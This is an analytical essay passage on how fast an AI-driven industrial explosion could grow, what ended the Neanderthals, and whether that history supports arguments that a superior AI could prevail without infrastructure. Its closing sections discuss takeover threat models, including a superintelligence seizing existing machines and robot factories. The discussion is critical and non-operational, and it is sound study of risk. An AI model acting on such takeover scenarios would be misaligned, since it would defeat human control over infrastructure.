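AI systems could also do more cognitive work by running on more chips, without robot bodies. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) identifies the rapid expansion of an AI workforce as one of three things that could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. How eagerly companies would invest in that expansion depends on how quickly a chip earns back its cost.

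Binder supplies figures for the calculation. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and performs 30 × 10^15 operations a second. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. If so, the server could do the work of 30 people working around the clock, or about 130 people working normal hours. If those 130 people each earned $70,000 a year, the server would replace labour worth $9.1 million a year and pay for itself in about two and a half weeks. Binder gives the payback time as about a week.

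Both results depend heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power, whose plausible range covers a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 100 times as much computing as the central estimate, the same server would take more than four and a half years to pay for itself. Wages would also fall as AI workers multiplied, which would lengthen the payback time. Even if a server paid for itself in two weeks and companies wanted many more chips, chipmakers would still need years to open new factories.

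Erdil raised this difficulty in the 2025 interview, when Patel suggested building a city of robot factories in the desert, a second Shenzhen. Erdil found that much more plausible than an explosion driven by software alone, but thought the city would be too small. The semiconductor industry draws materials from all over the world, and the whole supply chain would have to double. He and Besiroglu expect explosive growth to come from expanding everything at once inside the existing economy, where AI can use established suppliers and markets.

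Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pressed Binder on the same point. He replied that chips are a small share of the capital a growing economy needs, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by adding more capacity at once. One reader doubted that money could expand so complex an industry by that much, and thought the limit might appear by the fourth doubling. Another suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up, because they depend on EUV lithography.

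Binder's calculation already assumes that nothing can replace chips, so it accounts for them even though they are cheap. Its weakness is that each of its 398 industries contains thousands of products. If one company makes an essential machine and can only expand slowly, the industry average won't show it. Binder accepts that he could have missed a bottleneck in this way. Reducers, for example, would be easy to overlook in such tables.

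### Ore, energy and heat

Mining accounts for only about 1% of American output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only slightly. Binder examines copper most closely, because miners have already used up the best deposits. Average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. He estimates that miners would need twice as much equipment for each tonne of copper in an economy five times as large, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times as large. The ore would then be close to around 0.1% copper. Below that concentration, the copper sits inside ordinary rock and might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy to extract. But manufacturers could use aluminium instead for most electrical purposes. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs only half as much, and aluminium is plentiful in the Earth's crust.

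In a discussion of Forethought's article, one participant used history to defend the same conclusion. They argued that raw materials have not held back growth before because a larger economy has more workers and machines to gather them, and that a faster-growing economy would have even more. This precedent is better evidence about how much material can be gathered than about how quickly, since past growth left decades to find and open new mines.

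Energy is a more serious constraint. Building an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If industry switched to solar power with four hours of battery storage, Binder's doubling time on emergency schedules would lengthen from 0.9 to 1.5 years, not counting construction delays or consumption. A reader objected that four hours is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

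Better technology could loosen this constraint. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar power system that could reproduce quickly. Thin plastic panels would roll out over the ground and last one year instead of twenty-five. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the system would take about ten days to produce the energy needed to make its own materials, while today's panels take roughly a year. Allowing for the factories that make the system and the time they take to build, Binder finds that energy production could double in as little as ten days to a month, depending on the design.

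Thermodynamics leaves limited room to shorten the energy payback time further. Turning ore into metal takes a minimum amount of energy, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. Even if every material in the solar power system were made with the minimum energy, the payback time would fall only from ten days to three. Binder's limit also applies only to energy. He thinks robots, vehicles and chips could take longer to multiply because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

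The planet can also supply only so much energy. Binder calculates that his panels would deliver about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all of Earth's land. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, so energy use could double just over eight times before reaching that limit, while a thousandfold increase would take ten doublings. Reaching the limit would take a little more than eight years at one doubling a year, or about two months at one a week. Some materials would run short sooner. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the panels contain, would be enough for only about 100 terawatts, although seawater also contains iodine and a different design might avoid caesium.

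Nuclear power could supply more energy, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. A thousand times today's energy use would be 18,000 terawatts, or about 15% of the sunlight the planet absorbs. That much extra heat would warm the surface by roughly 10°C, based on a simple radiation balance. Solar power adds much less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway.

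These limits allow far more growth in robots than in industry as a whole. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each, about as much power as a human body uses. Binder's figures suggest this is too optimistic, since it would take more electricity than solar panels on all the land could deliver, and his robots use ten times as much power. Even so, by his figures those panels could run 6 trillion robots, tens of millions of times the number of humanoids built so far.

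### Hands and permits

An industrial explosion needs robots that can do most factory, mining and construction work, and robots in late 2026 cannot. Binder reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026) that the best systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models can direct robot arms and fly drones. These skills are far from those of a machinist or an electrician, which is consistent with Denain and Rivière's judgement in April that most humanoids do little useful work.

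Binder argues that poor control is what limits robots. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and people with simple hook prostheses can farm and weld. A machine with crude hands can therefore do skilled work if something intelligent enough controls it. Designers could also attach tools directly to a robot's arm so it wouldn't have to grip them. These examples are a good reason to expect better AI to make robots much more useful. They don't show that the robots would be fast or reliable enough to run a whole supply chain, because companies have mostly used remote control in places people couldn't go.

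Some tasks might take longer to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, Binder says, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. That would allow just over four doublings. This estimate assumes that people can move to where the remaining tasks are and learn to do them, which would be difficult in cases like Lee's Chilean mine, where someone must be on site for the last 1% of the work.

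Permits could delay even robots that work well. Binder expects regulation to slow construction but not stop it, because a place that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that refused them. If one American state banned them, factories would move to another. Even if the United States and China both held back, some other country would be tempted to allow them. Erdil also expects growth to vary mainly between jurisdictions. Their argument works better for factories than for mines, because mines have to be where the ore is.

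According to Forethought's outline of an interview with Binder, annual doubling is possible even under heavy regulation. The American tables include what companies spent complying with the rules in force in 2017, but they can't include the effect of a ban. A note accompanying a repost of the interview, Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. That is fair, because the calculation finds the fastest growth that the machinery allows and doesn't address whether governments and investors would pursue it.

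### Flies, rats and algae

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots might eventually multiply by looking at living things, which already reproduce much faster than factories. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats can do so in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat days or weeks as the shortest time in which robots could double their numbers.

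The comparison with flies and rats leaves out most of the supply chain, because they eat food that other organisms have already grown, while a robot economy would have to start from rock and sunlight. Algae live on sunlight and simple chemicals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. Binder points out, though, that algae can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold up a large structure, so nothing like them could power an industrial economy. These organisms show that fast replication is physically possible, but not that a system able to make turbines and chips could replicate as fast.

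In a second argument, Davidson and Hadshar extend their learning curves until robots reach the limit set by sunlight. Depending on the curve, the doubling time falls to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. No physical factory could copy itself in less than a second, so at least the steepest of these curves must flatten long before then.

Engineering gives better support for doubling in weeks. An engineer who commented on Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that a self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks if everything in it were five times smaller in each dimension. Most industrial processes speed up as they shrink, though the engineer noted exceptions, including ovens and electric motors. The small machines could multiply first and build full-sized ones later. Binder's solar design gives a similar timescale for energy. He cannot rule out doubling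 times of several days if very small machines did all their work on site and needed no long transmission lines, but that would require a kind of manufacturing nobody has yet developed.

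## What is known about how Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago. The claim that *Homo sapiens* displaced them without better infrastructure depends on what happened in the last few thousand years of that period, when both species lived in Europe. Researchers reconstruct those years from bones, stone tools and ancient DNA.

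### Arrival, overlap and interbreeding

*Homo sapiens* left Africa more than once. Some groups may have reached the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, more than 200,000 years ago (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025, *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*). *Hypothesis: A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* cites estimates that Neanderthals got about 5% of their ancestry from early contact with the modern human lineage, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. Neanderthals nevertheless lasted at least another 150,000 years.

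Modern humans arrived in Europe more than 45,000 years ago. They and Neanderthals then overlapped there for at least 5,000 years, according to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024). In the northwest, the overlap began around 47,000 years ago. But radiocarbon dates for bone tools from Belgium suggest that the two species never lived there at the same time.

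Some of these newcomers died out too. Sümer and colleagues studied the DNA of six people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany, and of a distant relative from Zlatý kůň in Czechia. All seven belonged to a population of a few hundred that has no living descendants.

All seven had Neanderthal ancestors. Inherited stretches of Neanderthal DNA get shorter with each generation, and their length suggests that the interbreeding happened 56 to 98 generations before these people lived, or 1,600 to 2,800 years at 29 years per generation. Adding this to the radiocarbon date of one Ranis individual puts the interbreeding between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago. Its duration is less certain, but the DNA fits interbreeding over many generations better than in a single one.

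People outside Africa today get 2 to 3% of their ancestry from Neanderthals, and all of them share the same episode of interbreeding. Interbreeding also happened later. Four early Europeans had Neanderthal ancestors only four to ten generations back, as Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026) note in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*.

However, none of the 16 Neanderthals from the past 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. This may be because children of mixed couples grew up mainly in *Homo sapiens* groups, or because interbreeding affected only a few local Neanderthal populations.

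### How the two populations differed

Only some of the differences between the two species are direct measurements:

| Feature | Neanderthals | Early *Homo sapiens* in Eurasia | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | About 10% larger on average | Smaller | Measured from skulls |
| Sites where a person's two copies of the genome differ | About 2 in 10,000 | 7 to 8 in 10,000 | Measured from DNA |
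| Long-term breeding population | Much smaller | Larger | Inferred from DNA |
| Tools | Varied with the maker | More uniform | Interpretation of finds |
| Group size and exchange networks | Probably smaller | Probably larger | Inferred from DNA, finds and habitat models |

Nobody has a direct count of either species. Researchers use DNA to estimate the effective population size, roughly the number of people who had children in each generation, but they need further assumptions to estimate the total. A population's recent size can also differ from its long-term size. A large share of DNA with two identical copies is a sign of a small population, and the two best-preserved genomes from Ranis and Zlatý kůň have about as much of it as a Neanderthal genome from Croatia. At least one early *Homo sapiens* group was therefore very small, even though its ancestors had been numerous.

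Evidence about Neanderthal networks is mixed. *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3* (Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2026) maps the regions that suited Neanderthals and modern humans, and the links between those regions. ScienceAlert reports that the areas best for Neanderthals were less well connected than those best for modern humans. Burke describes such networks as a safety net, because people could learn where animals had gone or use another group's territory in a crisis. But the maps show only where contact was likely.

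DNA from Neanderthals in Siberia's Altai region shows mating between close relatives. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found no such pattern in Belgium and France, where they obtained DNA from 27 Neanderthals. They conclude that these western groups were larger or better connected. The Altai was at the eastern edge of the Neanderthal range, so its small, inbred groups may not have been typical.

The evidence about intelligence is indirect. Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology at Harvard, says in an interview with Patel (*Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*) that primates with larger brains are usually better at solving problems. On that basis, he suggests that individual *Homo sapiens* may have been worse at processing information than individual Neanderthals. He adds that geneticists have found no obvious large change in DNA that would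 explain the expansion of *Homo sapiens*.

The archaeologist Steven Mithen instead infers from the shape of the brain that Neanderthals had words and grammar but not metaphor, and so found it harder to combine ideas from different areas of life. *Homo sapiens* had a larger cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps people learn words, and a rounder skull, which may have allowed better connections between brain regions. ABAI's *The Human-Neanderthal Bottleneck* summarises his case but warns against inferring too much about behaviour from anatomy, since bees do impressive things with tiny brains.

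Econlib quotes the writer Razib Khan on the archaeologist Ludovic Slimak's view that Neanderthals made each tool individually, while *Homo sapiens* produced standardised ones. Uniform tools suggest that people learned from one another and worked to a common pattern, but they are weak evidence of how clever each toolmaker was.

### Climate, inbreeding, disease, violence and absorption

Researchers have proposed many causes for the Neanderthals' disappearance, and several may have combined. Climate reduced the land that suited Neanderthals, but *The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia* estimates that the suitable area had been about as small around 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and Neanderthals survived each time. Burke and colleagues also find that good habitat remained available to both Neanderthals and modern humans, so they reject climate stress as the sole cause.

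Another old explanation is that Neanderthals disappeared because they ate too narrow a range of foods. But *Contextualizing wild cereal harvesting at Middle Palaeolithic Ghar-e Boof* reviews work on plant remains that suggests their diet was more varied.

Inbreeding could have made Neanderthals less healthy or less fertile. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* traces most late European Neanderthals to a population that spread from southwestern France about 65,000 years ago, so they were genetically very similar. If inbreeding had driven the final decline, harmful mutations should have accumulated over time. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues compared early and late Neanderthals on three measures of such mutations and found no significant increase. Benjamin Peter, one of the researchers, says in *The Neanderthal extinction mystery just got even stranger* (Day,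 2026) that the population in Belgium and France "does not seem to be dying out". The result counts against a late genetic collapse, but Neanderthals may still have been at a disadvantage throughout their history because their population was small.

The case for disease rests mainly on an analogy with the Americas, where European infections killed many Indigenous people. ABAI mentions disease as a possible cause. Small *Homo sapiens* groups could have been vulnerable too. Sümer and colleagues examined five immune genes in one Ranis individual and found that, for three of them, the two copies were identical. Low diversity in these genes can make it harder to adapt to new infections.

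Evidence of violence is also weak. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* concludes that nobody has substantiated claims of direct confrontations between Neanderthals and modern humans. Henrich points to violent conflicts in later human expansions. These conflicts make violence plausible in the Neanderthal case but don't show that it happened.

Absorption would have required little conflict. In the model by Amadei and colleagues, small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly join Neanderthal populations and interbreed with them. As quoted in The Debrief, they found that *Homo sapiens* genes could replace nearly all Neanderthal ones in 10,000 to 30,000 years. Even 10,000 years is about twice the minimum overlap in Europe. Absorption should also have left late Neanderthals with more and more *Homo sapiens* DNA, but none of the 16 had any from recent contact. It may have mattered in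 some places, but it is unlikely to be the main explanation in northwestern Europe.

### Simulating the extinction

A simulation can test whether several modest pressures could together have caused the Neanderthals' disappearance. Vidal-Cordasco, Rodríguez-Gómez and Marín-Arroyo (2026) built one for Europe in *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*. They used climate reconstructions to estimate how much plant growth each area supported. From this they worked out how many plant-eating animals lived there, how strongly other predators competed for them, and how many humans the area could feed. RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* reports that these estimates run from 55,000 to 27,000 years ago in thousand-year steps.

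The researchers then simulated how populations of both species grew, shrank and moved across this changing map, varying the number of *Homo sapiens* and how far bands travelled. Climate change alone broke up some local groups but rarely eliminated the species. *Por qué desaparecieron los neandertales* (Rueda, 2026) reports that Neanderthals died out in only 2% of simulations when the *Homo sapiens* population stayed small. Larger *Homo sapiens* populations made extinction much more likely. Most of the simulated extinctions happened between 48,000 and 39,000 years ago, which fits the archaeological dates well.

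In the model, Neanderthals could disappear even if *Homo sapiens* had no built-in advantage. Bad periods reduced both populations. A Neanderthal band could recover if it found mates in other bands nearby, so isolated bands were more likely to die out. Recovery was even harder if *Homo sapiens* had already moved into the empty land around a band. Rueda reports that Neanderthals died out in 16% of simulations when they travelled widely, and far more often when they didn't.

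These percentages are not the odds of what happened in history. *What 15,520 simulations say about Neanderthal extinction* (2026) describes one group of 12,982 runs, 98.2% of which ended in extinction. Because of that group alone, at least 82% of all 15,520 runs ended in extinction. The overall share depends heavily on how many runs the researchers gave each scenario. The model is stronger evidence that connections between groups can decide whether a population survives than that they decided whether Neanderthals survived.

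*Homo sapiens* played a smaller part in a simulation of the Iberian Peninsula. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* varied Neanderthal growth rates and the number of people the land could support, and ran the model a thousand times for each setting. Archaeology Magazine reports that Neanderthals were very sensitive to swings between cold and warm periods, and that the two species never met in most simulations. Burke and colleagues think the causes varied by region. They suggest that *Homo sapiens* may have played a more active part in western Europe, while the loosely connected Neanderthals of the southeast were more vulnerable to chance and to absorption into *Homo sapiens* populations.

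### How a small advantage becomes a replacement

Under competitive exclusion, an idea that goes back to the biologist Georgii Gause, even a slight advantage in growth can be decisive if it lasts. Let N be the number of Neanderthals and S the number of *Homo sapiens*, both living on the same food:

dN/dt = N[b − c(N + S)]

dS/dt = S[b + a − c(N + S)]

Here b is the growth rate when food is plentiful, c measures how much crowding slows growth, and a is the growth-rate advantage of *Homo sapiens*. Crowding slows both populations equally, so it cancels out of the ratio S/N, which grows by a factor of e^(at) in t years. With an advantage of 0.1% a year, the ratio grows by a factor of e^5, or about 148, in 5,000 years.

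The advantage is tiny from one generation to the next. Over 29 years it comes to about 3%, so *Homo sapiens* parents would raise 103 children to adulthood for every 100 raised by the same number of Neanderthals. The outcome also depends on the starting numbers:

| Annual advantage | Ratio after 5,000 years, starting from equal numbers | Ratio after 5,000 years, starting from 1 *Homo sapiens* per 99 Neanderthals |
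|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| 0.1% | 148 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.2% | 22,000 to 1 | 222 to 1 |

Suppose the land could feed 20,000 people and the two populations began equal. If *Homo sapiens* had a 0.1% advantage in annual growth, about 134 Neanderthals would remain after 5,000 years, few enough that a bad winter or a shortage of mates could wipe them out. If *Homo sapiens* began as 1% of the total, reaching that point would take about 4,600 years longer.

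This calculation shows that modern humans did not need to be dramatically superior to replace Neanderthals within the known period. It cannot identify the source of their advantage, which might have been warmer clothing, fewer infant deaths or help from neighbouring groups. It also assumes that both species depended on exactly the same resources. Burke and colleagues found that the two species preferred subtly different habitats, which would have weakened the competition between them. They suggest that competition for resources may not have been the main cause of the Neanderthals' disappearance.

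### Trade as the source of the advantage

The economists Richard Horan, Erwin Bulte and Jason Shogren proposed in *How Trade Saved Humanity from Biological Exclusion* (2005) that trade may have given *Homo sapiens* an advantage over Neanderthals. In their model, both species hunt the same animals, and some individuals hunt better than others. *Homo sapiens* can specialise and trade, so the best hunters hunt while others make other goods. Neanderthals do not divide their work this way. Trade gives *Homo sapiens* more meat and so more children, and their growing population leaves less game for Neanderthals.

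A made-up example shows how dividing work and trading can produce more meat. A good hunter brings home 4 kilograms of meat a day and a poor one brings home 1. Each needs a garment, which takes either of them five days to make. Over ten days without trade, each spends five days hunting and five days sewing, and together they get 25 kilograms of meat. If the good hunter hunts for all ten days and the poor hunter makes both garments, they get 40 kilograms.

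If every Neanderthal hunted 30% better, a similar pair without trade would get 32.5 kilograms, still less than the *Homo sapiens* pair. In the economists' model, a species can therefore lose the competition even though its individuals are better hunters.

The model assumes that *Homo sapiens* traded and Neanderthals did not. Henrich told Patel that trade goods moved between groups far back in the Palaeolithic, or early Stone Age. That makes trade among early *Homo sapiens* plausible, but the model also depends on Neanderthals having traded much less. Standardised tools are consistent with specialisation, though people can also copy a design without trading.

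### Henrich and cumulative culture

Henrich's explanation, cumulative culture, also relies on connections between people, but the knowledge that passes along them matters most. No single person has to invent or even understand the result.

Henrich's example is bitter cassava, a root that contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste, but people who only rinse it can still be slowly poisoned. South American communities developed a long process that makes it safe. Henrich thinks that families who prepared it more thoroughly were healthier and had more children, and that others copied them. When traders took cassava to Africa without the full method, people there began to suffer chronic poisoning.

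Copying can preserve useful details that nobody can explain. Researchers asked the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, how their bows worked. The Hadza understood part of the mechanics but not why the compression of the wood matters. Most deliberate changes to a good design make it worse, so following custom is often sensible. New versions can also arise from copying mistakes, and people keep the ones that work. Henrich expects a change with a large benefit to spread quickly, while one with a small benefit might take a thousand years.

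Cumulative culture is rare in nature because it is hard to start. Learning from others pays only if they already know something useful, and they will know little unless people have been learning from one another. Henrich suggests that three conditions helped our ancestors past this obstacle two or three million years ago:

- The climate changed slowly enough for parents' knowledge to remain useful, but too fast for genes to keep up.
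- Our ancestors had hands that could use tools.
- They may have lived in large groups for protection against predators, so there was a better chance that somebody nearby knew something worth copying.

He calls a population that shares knowledge in this way a collective brain. A larger and better-connected population has more people who might make a discovery and more who can preserve it. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes the resulting feedback, in which more people sustain more advanced technology and that technology supports more people. A population can therefore settle into one of two stable states, small with simple technology or large with advanced technology.

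Henrich applies this to Neanderthals, who had larger brains but, according to DNA evidence, lived in very small groups. *Homo sapiens* may have outcompeted them through better social institutions and a larger shared store of knowledge, perhaps including projectile weapons, even if its individuals were no cleverer. He compares this with the much later Inuit expansion from Alaska to Greenland. The Inuit, who had bows, dog sleds, whaling boats and customs that kept distant communities in touch, displaced the Dorset people. The Dorset had probably once had better technology, but as they spread out they lost contact with one another and began to lose that technology.

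This account explains how a species with smaller brains could outcompete one with larger brains, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The Neanderthals of Belgium and France were well connected, which doesn't fit well with the idea that Neanderthals lived in very small, isolated groups. A large population could also be a result of better technology, not only a cause of it, and the feedback model allows for both. Henrich accepts that nobody knows exactly what gave the expanding population its advantage. He suspects it was a combination of tools and social practices, as with the Inuit, and expects that the expansion came in waves, with collapses in between.

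## The argument from Neanderthals, premise by premise

Writers on AI bring up the Neanderthals for several purposes, usually in a sentence or two. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AI that people cannot compete with, considers systems that would outdo humans at manipulation, violence and war. It answers the question of whether humans could survive them with "Ask the neanderthals how that goes." It uses the comparison to warn that humans would lose, without addressing how long that would take. Other writers use the comparison to suggest that humans and AI will merge, or to argue about whether AI would have any reason to attack people.

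The closest published arguments about infrastructure start with early humans in general. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes our ancestors as "Squishy Things" with no hammers, smithies or mines, and fingers too weak to break a tree. Nobody watching them would have expected them to work steel or manipulate DNA, yet their descendants did both and walked on the Moon. Humans started with neither money nor machines, and Yudkowsky thinks that people forget this history when they ask where an AI would get money, or assume that it could do nothing interesting without a robot body.

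*Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It*, applies the same idea to industry. A handful of humans started naked on the savannah and eventually built a technological civilisation. A superintelligence should find this easier because it could start with the factories humans have already built.

Neither text mentions Neanderthals, and no published work appears to set out the whole argument in terms of them. Combining the two texts with comments from online forums gives this reconstruction:

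1. When *Homo sapiens* met the Neanderthals, it had little more infrastructure than they did.
2. *Homo sapiens* was more capable.
3. *Homo sapiens* outlasted the Neanderthals, and its descendants later built industry from nothing.
4. So a lack of infrastructure does not hold back a more capable intelligence.

The Neanderthal case adds a comparison that the savannah story lacks. If two kinds of human lived on the same land with similar tools and only one survived, something other than the tools probably made the difference.

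### Similar tools, different networks

Neither species had infrastructure in the ordinary sense, such as farms, mines or roads, though both had fire and stone tools. The Neanderthals may even have begun with an advantage, since they had lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years, while the newcomers had to learn where to find animals, water and good stone.

The premise is weaker if infrastructure includes the connections between groups. Econlib's *Pin factory 40000 BC* cites growing evidence that Neanderthal groups were smaller and more isolated than those of our ancestors, although DNA from Belgium and France suggests that some were well connected. Such networks take generations to build, and a clever newcomer cannot create one just by thinking. If these networks determined the outcome, *Homo sapiens* won partly because it had better infrastructure, and the example supports the argument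 that infrastructure would be a bottleneck.

The two species also needed much less than AI does. A band of *Homo sapiens* carried nearly everything it needed to make more *Homo sapiens*, and it got its food from the land. An AI system needs chips and electricity just to keep running, and chips have one of the longest supply chains in the world. Because both species could live without infrastructure, their contest is a poor model for one in which the newcomer depends on it.

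### What kind of advantage

If "more capable" means that individual *Homo sapiens* were cleverer, nobody has shown that line 2 is true. Neanderthals had larger brains on average, and Matthew Barnett, in a July 2024 comment on the forum post *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, calls the evidence that they were less intelligent "rather weak". If "more capable" means that the population as a whole was better at surviving and spreading, line 2 is much better supported, but mainly by the fact that *Homo sapiens* did survive and spread. That outcome then can't count as separate evidence of what greater capability achieves.

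*Homo sapiens* might also have been lucky. Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, used a simple simulation to compare luck with a built-in advantage. It starts with a row of 50 Neanderthal bands followed by 50 modern human bands. In each time step, every band has a 1% chance of dying and being replaced by a copy of one of its neighbours. A band that dies at the border between the species has one neighbour of each kind, and the two compete for its place. If each species wins half of these contests, the border wanders at random until one species has the whole row. If modern humans win slightly more often, the border tends to move towards the Neanderthal end.

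A time step in the simulation has no fixed length in years, so the table assumes a band lasts 20 years on average, which Shultz and colleagues treat as about one generation. They give the times for 50% and 55%, and the other times follow from the standard formula for a random walk.

| Contests won by modern humans | Chance that they take the whole row | Average time until one species is gone |
|---|---|---|
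| 50% | 50% | 50,000 years |
| 51% | 88% | 38,000 years |
| 52% | 98% | 24,000 years |
| 55% | Over 99.9% | 10,000 years |
| 60% | Over 99.9% | 5,000 years |

Luck alone would have been much too slow to replace the Neanderthals. Shultz and colleagues assume about 10,000 years of contact, and they cite estimates as short as 2,600 to 5,400 years. They add that modern humans also replaced the Denisovans and archaic populations in Africa, and that luck would have only a one-in-eight chance of favouring them all three times. This second argument is weaker, because a one-in-eight outcome is not very unlikely.

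The table also shows that a species needs a larger advantage to win quickly than to win at all. Modern humans who won 52% of contests would almost certainly prevail, but only after 24,000 years. The simulated time is probably too long because the bands compete along a single border. In the growth equations for competitive exclusion, where the two populations share all their land, an advantage of about 3% per generation can be enough for one to replace the other within 5,000 years.

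Neither model shows what the advantage was. Shultz and colleagues suggest that it could have been the combined effect of hundreds of tiny genetic differences, too small for archaeologists to detect. The advantage need not have involved thinking. *We Are the Neanderthals* (Pinheiro 2026) mentions the hypothesis that Neanderthals' robust bodies needed more energy, which would have put them at a disadvantage whenever food was short.

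### If numbers and culture decided it

Henrich's explanation, that *Homo sapiens* had a larger shared store of knowledge, leads some people to doubt that AI could succeed through intelligence alone. *Limits to Learning*, a forum essay based partly on Henrich's work, argues that people owe nearly all their abilities to imitating what others discovered by trial and error. On this view, an AI system attempting something unprecedented, such as taking over the world, would first have to try and visibly fail. The essay asks readers whether they would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every research paper from the next fifty years.

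Today's AI systems already learn from much of what people have written, so they would not have to rebuild human culture from scratch. They also have advantages of the kind that may have helped *Homo sapiens*. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) notes that an AI could copy itself perfectly, while evolution changes humans slowly. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. DeLong's *Would You Have Bet on the East African Plains Ape* happens to give the same figure for the number of anatomically modern humans alive 75,000 years ago. *If Anyone Builds It* puts little weight on such counts, because one running copy of a model is not much like one person.

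But the number of copies that can work at once depends on the supply of chips. If *Homo sapiens* won through numbers, the comparison suggests that an AI population's prospects depend on how many chips it can get, which is close to the opposite of line 4.

One common objection to historical comparisons is less serious for Neanderthals than for chimpanzees. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap in technological competence between chimpanzees and modern humans is a change from zero to one that nobody can repeat. Neanderthals made sophisticated tools and controlled fire, so their technology differed from that of *Homo sapiens* only in degree. Advanced AI and modern humans would also both have technology, although the gap between them might be much larger.

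### Forty thousand years without a factory

Line 3 joins two events about 40,000 years apart. The first is that *Homo sapiens* outlasted the Neanderthals, but this did not happen every time the two met. A capable species can fail many times before it succeeds. Neanderthals survived for at least 150,000 years after their early contact with the modern human lineage, and the people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň left no living descendants.

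Hindsight makes our ancestors' eventual success look more certain than it was. DeLong estimates that perhaps two million great apes, humans included, were alive 75,000 years ago. Between 10,000 and 400,000 of them were our ancestors, depending on which populations one includes. Few observers would have expected so small a group to succeed. Sahlins (2026), in *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties*, also cautions that theories of the Neanderthals' extinction often reflect the fears of the society that produces them. A version in which a cleverer rival takes over appeals to people who worry about AI, so it needs especially careful checking.

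The second event, building industry, took far longer. After the Neanderthals disappeared, people lived by hunting and gathering for nearly 30,000 more years. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, writing about 5,000 years ago, and steam-powered industry less than 300 years ago. Human brains changed little over that period, so a rise in individual intelligence probably doesn't explain the timing. The climate warmed after the last ice age, populations grew, and each generation inherited more knowledge and better tools.

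This history supports both sides. It shows that a species without factories can eventually build them, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that intelligence can overcome such a lack. But it took 40,000 years, and for most of that time people with brains like ours lacked the tools, surplus food and knowledge to go faster. A sceptic could use this delay as evidence that missing inputs hold back intelligence for a very long time.

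The delay may have had causes that would not affect AI. People take decades to grow up and learn a trade, and nobody can copy a skill directly into a child's brain. If Anyone Builds It argues that population growth which takes humans hundreds of years could take an AI minutes, given enough computers. Yudkowsky's essay imagines observers who have watched evolution for aeons and predict that humans will not fly across continents for at least another ten million years. The observers are badly wrong because humans improve their tools by thinking and teaching, without waiting for their bodies to evolve. AI could break with the human pace in the same way, which is a good reason not to treat that pace as a speed limit, but this doesn't establish how fast AI would progress.

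The other reply is that AI would begin in an industrial world. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a superintelligence would take control of existing machines, use today's robots to build better robot factories, and use DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it no longer needed human industry. Starting with existing industry removes most of the 40,000 years, since nobody would have to reinvent the furnace or the electric motor.

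However, it also changes the argument, because an AI that starts from human industry still relies on infrastructure, and the people who provide it might refuse to share it. *Homo sapiens* never depended on Neanderthals for anything comparable. Carlsmith raises a similar difficulty in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), calling the argument from humans' dominance over other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that humans will be able to control many aspects of how they build AI systems and how much power they give them, but leaves open whether that control will be good enough.

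### Counting generations instead of years

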